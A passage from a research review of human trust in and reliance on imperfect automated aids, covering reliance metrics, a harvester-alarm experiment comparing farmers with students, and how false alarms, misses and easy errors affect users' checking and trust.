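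Ten of the studies compare only the advice and the final answer with the truth. Another ten also consider the person's first answer, a method that dates from 2023. When only one of the first answer and the advice is correct, the two methods label the case as follows.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Without the first answer | With the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
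| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

The newer method yields two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in the first two rows where the person switches to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in the last two rows where the person keeps the right answer. The newer method excludes cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start, because the person may have ignored the advice. The older method counts those cases as appropriate reliance.

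The remaining two studies in the review use a third method, measuring whether the AI's influence improved or worsened the decision. None of the three methods suits an alarm very well, because a harvester driver gives no first answer before the alarm sounds and the methods don't subtract the effort of checking.

Like the aid's overall reliability, a person's overall rate of reliance can hide important differences. Two people can rely on the aid equally often even if one is much worse at choosing when to do so. For example, two participants in the harvester's false-alarm group could each check 60 of the 240 events. One who checks the 60 alarms can catch all ten false alarms, while one who checks events at random can expect to catch two or three of the eleven errors.

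*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two failings. It compares a person's expected score, *B*, with two benchmarks. *R* is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker, and *R*ᵐ is the best score anyone could reach while relying on the AI as often as this person does. *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from failing to tell when the AI's judgment is better. The second harvester participant's extra losses are all of the latter kind.

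In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice on used-car prices from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Those who saw the separate assessments scored higher on appropriate reliance, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

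Anyone who followed every piece of advice would have been right 75% of the time without judging any of the cases. Mishra and colleagues separated the cases where following or overriding the AI was correct from those where it was harmful. They found that people followed the AI more often when its two assessments agreed, but did not get better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign that its advice was more reliable.

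Trust ratings cannot fill this gap. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may greatly trust a system just because it tends to agree with them. In the harvester experiment, a single rating at the end of the hour could not show whether someone trusted the alarms, the silence or both.

Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to compare trust, reliance and capability directly as quantities, using a game in which people hand over a share of a sorting task to a robot that can manage 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces. Matching percentages would be a poor guide for the harvester, though. If an alarm is right 83% of the time, it doesn't follow that the participant should rely on 83% of alarms. The participant should check all of them if a look takes less than 2.5 seconds at the edge.

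A more basic weakness of scoring each case by its result is that identical decisions can receive different scores. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with two identical loan applications. An AI gives the same advice on both, and the lender follows it, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The first decision is scored as appropriate reliance and the second as over-reliance, although the lender had no way to tell the applications apart.

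They propose judging the strategy instead, and consider reliance appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. That knowledge can include the kind of error the AI tends to make. In one of their examples, a user knows that an AI rarely gives false positives, so the user accepts its positive recommendations and examines only the negative ones. The miss group in the harvester study arrived at much the same strategy. The checking rule also takes into account the time and effort of examining an output, so it can be sensible to accept an output even when checking would improve the result.

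If we judge reliance by its outcome, all 123 people who failed to catch the exception error relied on the alarm inappropriately. If we judge it by the person's strategy, people in the miss group had a good reason to act on the alarm when looking would have delayed them by more than 0.29 seconds at the edge. Participants in the false-alarm group who acted on an alarm without looking made a poor decision, even though a deer was there five times out of six.

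## How did farmers differ from people without farming experience?

For the first harvester experiment, Sanchez recruited twenty young men in Iowa and Illinois who had driven tractors and combine harvesters. The dissertation calls them farmers and compares them with the twenty students from the second experiment whose alarm also made errors throughout the hour. In each group, ten people used an alarm whose errors were mostly false alarms, and the other ten used one that made mostly misses, failing to signal when deer were present.

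Sanchez expected errors to reduce the farmers' trust and reliance more than the students', because people accustomed to highly reliable machinery might be less willing to accept any failure. The results supported this only for alarms. The differences below are calculated from the statistical tables in the dissertation's appendix.

| Measure | Farmers compared with students | *F* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
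| Alarms checked | 7 more | 11.9 | .001 |
| Silent events checked | 12 fewer | 0.63 | .43 |
| All events checked | 4 fewer | 0.06 | .81 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points apart | 0.26 | .62 |
| Estimated reliability | 0.5 percentage points apart | 0.02 | .90 |
| Total time spent looking | 54 seconds apart | 7.14 | .01 |

The difference in alarm checks between farmers and students is fairly large (*F*(1, 34) = 11.9, *η²* = .25). Forty people in four groups should leave 36 degrees of freedom, not 34, but correcting this would barely change the result. Farmers and students with the same version of the alarm received the same number of alarms, so unequal totals did not inflate this difference as they did the difference between error types.

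Farmers and students treated alarms differently but gave almost the same ratings of trust and reliability. Those ratings covered the whole system, not just the alarms.

The dissertation's text does not mention the difference in looking time and says farming experience had no effects beyond those it reports. Farmers and students pressed the spacebar almost equally often, so one group must have held the view open longer per look, but the appendix gives no averages to show which.

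### Where the extra checks came from

Sanchez traces the difference to the miss group, whose alarms were correct until the single false alarm near the end. Most students in that group eventually acted on alarms without checking them, but Sanchez reports that at least 70% of the farmers kept checking throughout the hour.

The straight lines Sanchez fitted to the data give a less stable picture. The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of farmers who checked, and the last column shows the percentage of students who checked at the end of the hour.

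| | Start | End of first half | Start of second half | End | Students at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms: false-alarm group** | 88% | about 100% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| **Alarms: miss group** | 88% | 70% | 83% | 52% | 12% |
| **Silence: false-alarm group** | 69% | 20% | 30% | 13% | 31% |
| **Silence: miss group** | 92% | 46% | 47% | 67% | 65% |

In the last half hour, the share of alarms that farmers in the miss group checked fell from 83% to 52%. They still checked far more than the students did, but they too were starting to accept alarms without checking them.

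Sanchez's claim that farmers failed to adjust to the alarm's criterion is also inaccurate. In the first half hour, farmers with the false-alarm version already checked alarms significantly more than farmers with the miss version (χ² = 17.14, *η²* = .35), while the two student groups did not yet differ. The test overstates the certainty of this difference, as it did for the students, but it gives no sign that farmers responded more slowly than students to the kind of error.

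Farmers generally checked more alarms than students, but the data don't establish that the type of error changed how much more. Farmers made about ten more alarm checks than students in the miss group and about five more in the false-alarm group. With so few people, the gap between those two differences could plausibly be anything from about −3 to 14 alarms. Sanchez would need a significant interaction between experience and error type to show that the effect of farming experience was confined to the miss group, or stronger there, but the interaction reported in the appendix for alarm checks was not significant (*F* = 1.62, *p* = .211).

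### The early drift towards silence

Farmers in the miss group also came to rely more on the alarm's silence during the first half hour. The share who checked when the alarm was silent fell from 92% to 46% among farmers and from 83% to 67% among students. The alarm was already missing deer, so the farmers had good reason to keep checking.

Sanchez suggests that the farmers drew on their experience with other machines. Designers of farm vehicles tend to set a low threshold for alarms, so an error is more likely to be a false alarm than a miss. An operator used to such machines would have learned that when no alarm sounds, there is usually no problem. The only source for the claim about designers is a personal communication from A. Greer, and Sanchez did not ask the participants what errors they were used to.

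In the second half hour, these farmers looked more often again, and by the end they were checking about as often as the students when the alarm was silent. If they did arrive with a false expectation, an hour of using this alarm seems to have corrected it.

### Why farmers might doubt an alarm

Sanchez offers different explanations for the farmers' extra alarm checks. One is that farm automation seldom errs unless something has broken, so farmers may have taken any error as a sign of lasting damage. But someone who thinks a detector is broken should also rate it less reliable and trust its silence less. The farmers' reliability ratings were almost the same as the students', and they checked no more often than the students when the detector was silent.

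Sanchez also suggests that collisions seemed worse to farmers. A harvester is expensive, and hitting something can disable it when there is little time to bring in the crop. This explanation fits the ratings better, since a person can think an alarm very reliable and still check it because an error would be so serious. It does not fit the behaviour during silence. In the miss group, silence was wrong more than twice as often as an alarm, so people who feared collisions had more reason to check the silence, but the farmers checked it less than the students did for much of the hour.

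Sanchez uses the low criterion of farm machinery only to explain the drift towards silence, but it could also explain the alarm checks. People who expect false alarms have reason to look when an alarm sounds and to relax when it doesn't. Their overall trust may not differ from other people's, because doubts about alarms and confidence in silence could cancel out in a single rating. The changes in the second half hour also fit this explanation, since farmers in the miss group began to check alarms less and silence more, as people would if they found that this alarm mostly missed deer.

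Another result in the appendix supports this. Experience and error type did interact in the number of mistakes people made in avoiding deer (*F* = 7.57, *p* = .009), though Sanchez does not discuss it. In one population, people with the miss version made about 3.6 more mistakes than people with the false-alarm version, and in the other the version made no difference. The appendix does not identify the populations, but the records of looking suggest that the version affected the farmers. They checked nearly every alarm, which would catch false alarms, but neglected to check when there was no alarm during the half hour when about half the misses occurred.

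Still, nobody planned this explanation in advance, and the farmers' lower rate of checking during silence could easily be chance. New experiments could separate the possibilities:

- If farmers read errors as damage, telling them after each error that the alarm is working normally should bring their checking closer to the students'.
- If they feel collisions as costlier, the difference should persist after they have learned how the alarm errs. Asking both populations how bad a collision would be should also help to predict who checks.
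- If they expect false alarms, they should say so when asked before the session. Operators whose own machines mostly miss things should show the reverse pattern, and a longer session should make the difference fade.

Sanchez gave some of the students a half hour with a perfect alarm, but the farmers' alarm made its first error within two minutes. Giving farmers the same error-free half hour would also let researchers compare the two groups before any error and see whether farmers came to the simulator already wary of alarms or became wary after seeing the alarm fail.

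### Other differences between the groups

Each group had ten people, so one person accounts for ten percentage points, and chance can produce large differences between groups. For example, the two farmer groups had the same training and nearly two minutes with the same alarm behaviour before the first error, yet their fitted lines for checks of silence start at 69% and 92%.

The farmers averaged about seven years of experience with agricultural vehicles, but the appendix implies that one of their two groups had about three years more than the other, a statistically significant difference. Comparing farmers who had false alarms with farmers who had misses therefore also compares people with different amounts of experience.

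The farmers and students also differed in ways other than farming experience. Sanchez tested the farmers in the Midwest on a laptop with a 15.4-inch screen and gave each a John Deere hat. The students took part at Georgia Tech for course credit, using desktop computers with 19-inch screens. The farmers were 23 on average, about four years older than the students, and scored lower on three of the four ability tests.

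| Test | Farmers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Digit-symbol substitution, a timed test of speed | 63 | 73 |
| Shipley vocabulary | 29 | 31 |
| Paper folding, a test of spatial reasoning | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Reverse digit span, a test of memory | 6.3 | 7.1 |

The memory scores did not differ significantly. The difference in speed is the biggest problem, because the older adults in the second experiment were also slower than the students on the digit-symbol test and checked more alarms. Sanchez thinks the older adults needed longer to work out how the alarm erred. The same could be true of the farmers, though their early response to error type makes this less likely. Sanchez's analysis did not adjust for any of these scores.

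A fairer study would compare farmers and non-farmers of similar age and ability, recruited in the same region and tested on the same equipment. It still would not show whether any difference came from the farmers' knowledge of farming or their practice with automation.

Sanchez recorded people's years of experience with agricultural vehicles but did not test what they knew about harvesting, even though the 2006 conference paper by Sanchez and colleagues has "domain knowledge" in its subtitle. The subtitle of their 2014 journal article has "experience" instead.

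The task also gave farmers little chance to use such knowledge. An experienced operator in a real field might doubt an alarm because dust or a fence post often sets it off, or look harder near woodland where deer shelter. In the simulator, errors followed a schedule unrelated to the field, and anyone who looked could see whether a deer was there. Farmers could bring habits, expectations and a sense of how serious a collision would be, but they had no special way to tell a true alarm from a false one. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what people carry over from other machines than of how knowledge of the work improves their judgement.

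In the false-alarm group, the farmers' extra checks were probably worthwhile because each check took little time. In the miss group, however, checking every alarm could save at most one acre, so checking more alarms does not in itself show better judgement.

### Pilots who kept using faulty automation

Riley's *Operator reliance on automation* (1996) had suggested the opposite. Gawron's review of research on complacency, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), describes the experiments. Participants had to classify characters as letters or numbers while moving a marker back to its target whenever it strayed. They could hand the classification over to an automated system, which was right 50% or 90% of the time.

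Only about 35% of students used the automation under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. Sanchez reports that pilots were more likely than students to rely on the faulty automation, even though they had more experience with automated systems.

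Riley's explanation was that an error in this task had far less serious consequences than one on the flight deck. Sanchez adds that sorting letters from numbers may have been too different from flying to bring out the pilots' usual habits. On this view, farmers were cautious in the harvester simulator because it resembled their own work.

That could reconcile the two results, but low stakes alone cannot, because the farmers' stakes were also low. They lost only an acre on a counter when they had a collision in the simulator. Pilots and farmers may also have learned different things from their own machines. Lee and See attribute a similar difference between pilots and students to the pilots' familiarity with automation. Pilots whose equipment rarely fails might keep using a faulty aid, and farmers whose equipment often gives false alarms might keep checking a good one.

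The two studies also measured different behaviour. Riley's participants chose between using the automation and doing the job by hand, while the farmers kept the alarm on and chose when to verify it. A pilot who left the automation on may have been watching it closely, and a farmer who checked every alarm was still using the aid. To tell whether the setting or the profession made the difference, researchers would have to give pilots and farmers the same choices in familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

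## Do false alarms damage trust more than misses?

Many systems besides farm machinery give frequent false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers in almost all safety-related workplaces set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses few critical events. They warn that frequent false alarms can reduce operators' trust. Misses can reduce it too, and researchers disagree about which error does more damage.

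In the mine-search experiment *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the researchers expected more false alarms to reduce trust, because people notice false alarms more easily. By contrast, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do.

### What people say they trust

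A driving-simulator experiment by Gupta, Bisantz and Singh (2001), which Sanchez reviews, seems to show that false alarms damage trust more than misses. A system warned drivers of coming skids, and they trusted it less when its threshold produced many "false alarms" than when it produced many "misses". However, Gupta and colleagues counted early warnings as false alarms and late ones as misses, so the system made neither error in the strict sense. Drivers may simply have found early warnings more annoying than late ones.

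Dixon and Wickens compared false alarms with misses in a drone simulator in 2003. Participants followed a flight path, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm to help them detect failures, and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had alarms that were 67% reliable. One group's alarm errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The false-alarm group rated its alarm as more reliable than the miss group did, though each group underestimated its alarm's reliability.

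A year later, Dixon and Wickens repeated the comparison with alarms that made three errors of one kind for every one of the other. This time, trust did not differ between alarms that mostly gave false alarms and those that mostly missed, and the ratings were close to the alarms' actual reliability. The researchers had told participants roughly how reliable the alarm would be and where its threshold was set, so participants may have had little to learn from the errors.

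| Experiment | Errors compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skid warning, 2001 | Early and late warnings | Less trust with early warnings |
| Drone gauges, 2003 | Only false alarms and only misses | Lower perceived reliability with misses |
| Drone gauges, 2004 | Three to one, either way | No difference in trust |
| Harvester, 2006 | Ten to one, either way | Less trust with misses |
| Mine search | 12 false alarms and 5 misses, or 6 and 11 | No difference in trust |

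Only one experiment here found that "false alarms" damaged trust more than misses did, and it had no real false alarms. It is therefore weak support for the common belief that false alarms do more harm. However, people rated the aid as a whole, so doubts about its alarms and confidence in the aid when it stayed silent could have cancelled out.

### Does each error affect only one response?

Meyer's distinction between responses to alarms and responses to silence leads to a more precise prediction. False alarms lower the share of alarms that are correct but barely change how often silence is correct, while misses do the reverse. If people respond rationally, false alarms should therefore reduce only reliance on alarms, and misses only reliance on silence.

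Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) challenged this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article the following year. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), one group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one producing only misses and the other only false alarms. Misses made people rely less on the aid's silence but didn't change how they responded to alarms, as Meyer's account predicts. False alarms, however, reduced both reliance on silence and responses to alarms. The false-alarm group also did worse at a separate tracking task than both the miss group and the group with no aid.

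The tracking result has two possible explanations. People who distrust the aid's silence have to keep looking away from the tracking task to check for misses. But false alarms also pull attention away from tracking, so scores would fall even among people who completely trusted the silence. Because both would lower the tracking score, the score alone cannot distinguish them, though a record of when people looked could.

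A false alarm might reasonably make someone doubt an aid's silence as well, because it could mean that the aid is bad at telling signal from noise and will probably miss things too. But it could also mean that the aid has a low threshold for sounding an alarm, which would make its silence especially safe to trust. A new user cannot tell which is true. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm aid never missed anything, so people who kept doubting its silence were mistaken, but they could only have learned that from experience.

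Some evidence suggests that false alarms and misses have separate effects. In the 2004 drone experiment, people whose alarm mostly missed failures responded faster when it did sound, presumably because they acted without checking the gauges first. In the 2003 experiment, the miss group found fewer targets on the ground, presumably because they spent more time watching the gauges while the alarm was silent. Both explanations are inferred from performance rather than from records of where people looked. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded pilots' eye movements in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, using aids that were 60% reliable, and described their results as consistent with Meyer's distinction.

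The harvester experiment provides another test, though Sanchez did not use it as one. After half an hour with a perfect alarm, 31% of one group of ten younger adults and 13% of another were still checking during silence, compared with 18% and 7% in the two groups whose alarm had given false alarms. False alarms did not visibly make participants rely less on the alarm's silence, although a modest effect could go undetected in groups this small. In the false-alarm groups, the alarms were also right 83% of the time, so participants had less reason than users of a 60% reliable aid to think the detector was poor.

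Other experiments have found that one type of error can affect how people respond to both alarms and silence. Rice (2009) tested aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced reliance on alarms and slightly reduced reliance on silence, while misses had the opposite pattern. Rice and McCarley (2011) found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues, with false alarms affecting both responses and misses only one. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested directly whether the two responses are independent, and Schuler counts their result among the evidence that false alarms affect both.

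Schuler lists a 2017 study by Chancey and colleagues as support for the opposing view, that false alarms and misses have separate effects. In a 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey argued that false alarms change how users respond to alarms by changing their trust. If so, a general loss of trust could plausibly also change how users act when the alarm is silent.

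Users' responses to alarms and to silence are distinct but probably not independent. False alarms mainly affect how users respond to alarms, while misses mainly affect how they respond when the system is silent. The spillover that researchers have found most often is that false alarms also affect how users respond to silence.

Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that people followed alarms without checking more often when more of the alarms were right (a slope of .74), and relied on silence more often when silence was right more often (.89). The slopes did not differ significantly (*p* = .37). But the analysis related responses to alarms only to the accuracy of alarms, and reliance on silence only to the accuracy of silence, so it could not detect any spillover from false alarms to reliance on silence.

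### When people stop responding to alarms

After enough false alarms, people may ignore a true one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a name that goes back to work by Breznitz in 1984. Sanchez points out that in many early experiments on the effect, participants could not look at anything else before deciding whether to respond. Someone who doubted an alarm could act on that doubt only by ignoring the alarm.

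Some people in such experiments ignore every alarm or respond to every alarm. Others respond about as often as alarms are true, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy if ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one are equally bad. When 70% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for someone who responds to all of them.

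In four experiments that Schuler reviews, Manzey and colleagues (2014) tested how being able to check alarms affects people's responses to them. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant alongside another task, with alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not check the alarms, many ignored those that were usually false. Some participants ignored at least nine alarms in ten, but only in conditions where half or fewer of the alarms were true. When participants could check, they left far fewer alarms unanswered, even when checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when the other task became more demanding.

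Checking weakens the cry-wolf effect because it gives people an easier way to be cautious than acting on every alarm. A driver who doubts a collision warning can quickly glance at the road, which prevents both a needless swerve and a crash. The driver still distrusts the warning, but an experiment that records only whether people eventually respond correctly to alarms would not detect that distrust.

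If checking takes enough time or effort, people ignore alarms even when they could check. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 students steered a simulated drone and searched four images for threats, with an aid that signaled whether a threat was present. They had to leave the steering display to see the images. For one group of 25, only 8 of the aid's 44 alarms were true.

| Response in that group | First quarter | Last quarter |
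|---|---|---|
| Followed the alarm without checking | 26% | 6% |
| Ignored the alarm without checking | 8% | 36% |
| Checked the alarm | 66% | 59% |
| Relied on silence without checking | 47% | 66% |

These students became less willing to follow alarms, more than four in five of which were false, but more willing to rely on silence, which was correct 96% of the time. As in the harvester experiment, many false alarms did not stop people from learning that silence was safe.

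Ignoring the alarms was also a good strategy. A correct decision about a threat earned up to five points, and Schuler estimates that students lost about four points in steering performance each time they checked. On an average alarm, a student would earn about 4.1 points by ignoring it, 1.0 by checking it and at most 0.9 by following it. Students who checked therefore lost points, even though the cry-wolf effect is often described as a harm. Missing a threat only forfeited the five points here. The conclusion would change if a miss carried a heavy penalty, as it might for a real drone crew.

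### Why the results conflict

Whether people could check the alarms only partly explains the disagreement. The drone participants could always look at the gauges, yet in the 2003 study those who got false alarms detected fewer system failures than those whose alarm missed failures, and fewer than those with no alarm. They seem to have ignored many alarms instead of verifying them. They were also flying and searching the ground at the same time, so this fits the result Manzey and colleagues obtained when they increased the workload.

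Workload can also make misses look worse. Sanchez suggests that the extra looking misses require may have lowered the 2003 miss group's trust ratings. When other work leaves no time for looking, however, people who get false alarms may start ignoring them. The same busy setting could then lower trust ratings in the miss group and worsen detection in the false-alarm group, as happened in 2003.

Another possible explanation is how noticeable each error is. Misses are usually easier to overlook than false alarms, but how much easier varies greatly between experiments. In the harvester simulator, a collision message made misses almost as noticeable as false alarms. In Gupta's experiment, the "misses" were late warnings that also made a noise, so the difference in noticeability should have been smaller than usual. Yet this was the experiment in which drivers trusted the system with false alarms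 less, so noticeability alone cannot explain that result.

False alarms and misses also differ in their consequences. In a pharmacy, an unnecessary warning about a pill causes a short interruption, but a missed error can result in a patient getting the wrong medicine. Bliss and Gilson (1998) argued that misses usually have worse consequences, though Sanchez gives the counterexample of a false alarm that leads a crew to shoot down a civilian airliner. The drivers in Gupta's study and in Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) had no stated payoff, so they had to judge for themselves how bad each error was.

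Cotte and colleagues kept a collision detector's sensitivity constant and changed only its criterion for sounding an alarm. Drivers whose detector gave many false alarms drove faster than those whose detector missed many obstacles, and the gap grew during the session. The faster drivers had apparently learned that they could count on the detector to warn them. Maltz and Shinar (2004) seem to contradict this, since in their simulator false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily and misses had no significant effect. But both results could be true if drivers brake when the alarm sounds and speed up between alarms because they take silence to mean the road is clear. Their average speed could then rise or fall depending on how often the alarm sounds.

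The number of alarms may also determine whether people use them at all. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam videos and measured how quickly they reacted to hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and three beeps warned of it 80% of the time. Drivers located hazards faster with the beeps, by about 400 milliseconds when the warning came half a second early. In the second, half the videos had no hazard, and the beeps sometimes sounded in those videos too. The warnings no longer helped drivers detect real hazards, whether 80% or 50% of them were true.

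Song and Wolfe's experiments don't isolate the effect of false alarms, because they also halved the share of videos with a hazard between the experiments and gave drivers a different task. In the first experiment, drivers only had to say whether the hazard was on the left or the right, so they could safely get ready to answer as soon as they heard a beep. In the second, they first had to decide whether there was a hazard. Song and Wolfe lean towards the view that people tolerate misses but not false alarms, and note that their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms, compared with eight or fewer in some earlier simulator studies where warnings kept their effect. An experiment to test this view would have to keep the task and the frequency of hazards the same.

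### Comparing equal amounts of error

Results can also conflict because the aids being compared differ in more than the kind of error they make. In the overtaking study by Lehto and colleagues, for example, drivers earned less money with the version that gave many false alarms, but that version was also less reliable overall.

Two aids with the same stated reliability may not be equivalent. Schuler gives the numbers for a drone experiment that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, which is probably the final version of the 2003 experiment. The alarm correctly signalled ten failures, and the researchers added either five false alarms or five misses. Ten correct signals out of fifteen events gives a reliability of 67% in both cases, but this leaves out the time when nothing was wrong and the alarm was correctly silent.

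In the false-alarm group, 5 of 15 alarms were wrong. In the miss group, no alarm was wrong, and the five misses were scattered through a much longer period of silence. If that silence amounted to 100 stretches in which a failure could have occurred, silence was wrong 5% of the time, compared with a third of the alarms in the false-alarm group. This difference could make false alarms change behaviour more, even if people had no special dislike of them. If Dixon and colleagues calculated their 60% in the same way, it could also explain part of the harm they found from false alarms.

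The same problem can make people look more sensitive to misses. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), people's willingness to follow alarms without checking fell by about a quarter when the share of alarms that were correct dropped from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on silence fell by about as much when the share of silences that were correct dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey thought participants were trying especially hard to avoid missing something. But the chance that an alarm was wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the chance that silence was wrong rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people notice proportional changes in the chance of error, they responded to false alarms and misses in much the same way.

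In Johnson's 2004 thesis, *Type of automation failure*, participants watched a radar screen and a set of engine gauges, with an aid for the gauges that was 80% reliable. Overall reliance did not differ significantly with the type of error, but Mayer and colleagues report that people whose aid gave mostly false alarms had the lowest overall scores. The reliance measure covered responses to both alarms and silence. If false alarms made people doubt the alarms and misses made them doubt the silence, overall reliance could have been similar even though the two groups behaved quite differently.

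### Errors with different causes

Two recent studies use "error type" to mean why a system was wrong, not whether it gave a false alarm or missed something. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), students advised a school on whether to close, and the school should close if at least six inches of snow fell. They saw forecasts that led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time. The errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather in the first experiment (208 participants) and from a faulty algorithm in the second (163 participants).

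Short expected people to forgive bad luck with the weather more readily than a bad calculation. Overall trust at the end was lower in the faulty-algorithm experiment (*p* = .04), but students followed the forecasts about as often (*p* = .33) and were about as accurate (*p* = .07) in both experiments.

The difference in trust is difficult to attribute to the cause of the errors. Students could detect the faulty algorithm only when the forecast came with raw data, yet the drop in trust tended to appear in the forecasts without raw data, which were the same in both experiments. The students might have judged these forecasts more harshly after seeing the ones with raw data, or the two samples might have differed. The experiments also don't allow a comparison between false alarms and misses. For example, the 90% reliable forecaster made one false alarm without raw data and one miss with raw data,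 so any effect of the type of error can't be separated from the effect of the data.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had 130 people correct an image classifier trained to recognise cats and dogs. Participants saw 15 pictures at a time, five of them mislabelled. For half the participants, the mislabelled pictures showed cats and dogs; for the rest, they showed animals such as squirrels, which the classifier had not been trained to recognise. A yellow border marked every wrong label as a low-confidence answer.

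| Measure | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how it works, from 1 to 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| How well it performs, from 1 to 5 | 3.14 | 3.38 |
| Willingness to rely on it, from 1 to 7 | 3.51 | 3.60 |
| Errors corrected, of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

Participants felt they understood the classifier better when it failed on unfamiliar animals (*p* = .039), but they did not rate its performance significantly higher or feel more willing to rely on it. Harris and colleagues tested several ratings, so one result at that level could easily be chance. People also worked slightly faster and corrected slightly fewer errors in that condition. A plausible reason is that when an error has an obvious excuse, people feel they know where the next one will be. The yellow borders already showed everyone where to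 look, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people treat errors that come without warning.

### What can be predicted for a given system

The best starting point for assessing a particular aid is how often its alarms and its silences will be correct at the real frequency of hazards. If a designer lowers the criterion for an alarm, people with enough experience of the aid will probably follow its alarms less readily and rely more on its silence. This prediction agrees with the harvester results, Cotte's driver results and Schuler's meta-analysis.

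People who doubt an alarm will mostly check it if checking is quick and they have time. If they can't check, or if other tasks take up all their attention, a low alarm threshold is likely to produce a cry-wolf effect, in which they ignore the alarms. A designer can find out which situation applies before building anything by measuring how long a check takes and what the operator would have to stop doing.

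It is much harder to predict exactly how often people will check. In Schuler's pooled data, people became more likely to follow alarms without checking than to check them once about 70% of alarms were right. The same shift occurred for silence at about 60%. But in the harvester experiment, the younger adults who encountered false alarms throughout were still checking about 83% of alarms at the end of the hour, even though 83% of the alarms were right. Checking took less than a second in that experiment, whereas Schuler's figures combine tasks in which it took very different amounts of time and effort. Schuler's figures also rest on only three studies of checking during alarms and two of checking during silence.

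A designer also cannot predict from the criterion alone which version people will say they trust more, or how much false alarms will make them doubt the aid when it is silent. To find out, researchers would have to test the aid with its intended users under a realistic workload, record responses to alarms and silence separately, and give some users an error-free version for comparison.

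## Do obvious or recent errors cost more trust?

Users can form quite different opinions of two aids that have the same criterion and make the same number of errors. A miss may seem excusable if the hazard was hard to see, or absurd if it was easy to see. It may also come in the first minute or after half an hour without a mistake.

### Failing at something easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested the effect of obvious errors in two studies in 2006. People searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets either on trials that people find easy or on trials they find difficult. The second study compared three aids. One erred only on difficult trials. The other two also erred on easy trials, one by missing targets and the other by raising false alarms.

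In both studies, people who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, disagreed with it more, and performed worse overall than people who saw it fail only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms on easy trials had similar effects.

These users seem to have inferred that a machine that fails at something easy cannot be trusted with something hard. In the first study they were wrong, because the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones. But they would have had trouble discovering this without feedback, because someone who cannot find a difficult target cannot tell whether the aid has missed it too. People therefore have to judge an aid largely by its results on easy cases, where they can see its misses for themselves.

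An aid that misses easy targets can be a better partner than one that misses the same number of hard targets. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard targets, and a user working alone finds all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If the aid misses only 15 easy targets, the user will catch all 15, and together they will find all 100. If it misses only 15 hard targets, the user will catch about nine of them, and together they will find about 94.

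The inference is sound when the same things make a task hard for both the person and the machine. A camera that misses a large animal close by in daylight will probably miss a small one at dusk. Suppose, for illustration, that an aid is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one finds 99% of easy targets and 80% of hard ones, and a poor one finds 85% and 55%. Before seeing any errors, the user should expect the aid to find about 68% of hard targets. A miss on a hard target should lower that estimate to 63%, and a miss on an easy target should lower it to 57%, because a poor aid is 15 times as likely as a good one to miss an easy target.

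The inference fails when a machine's abilities are largely unrelated, which people may be slow to recognise. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### When easy errors made little difference

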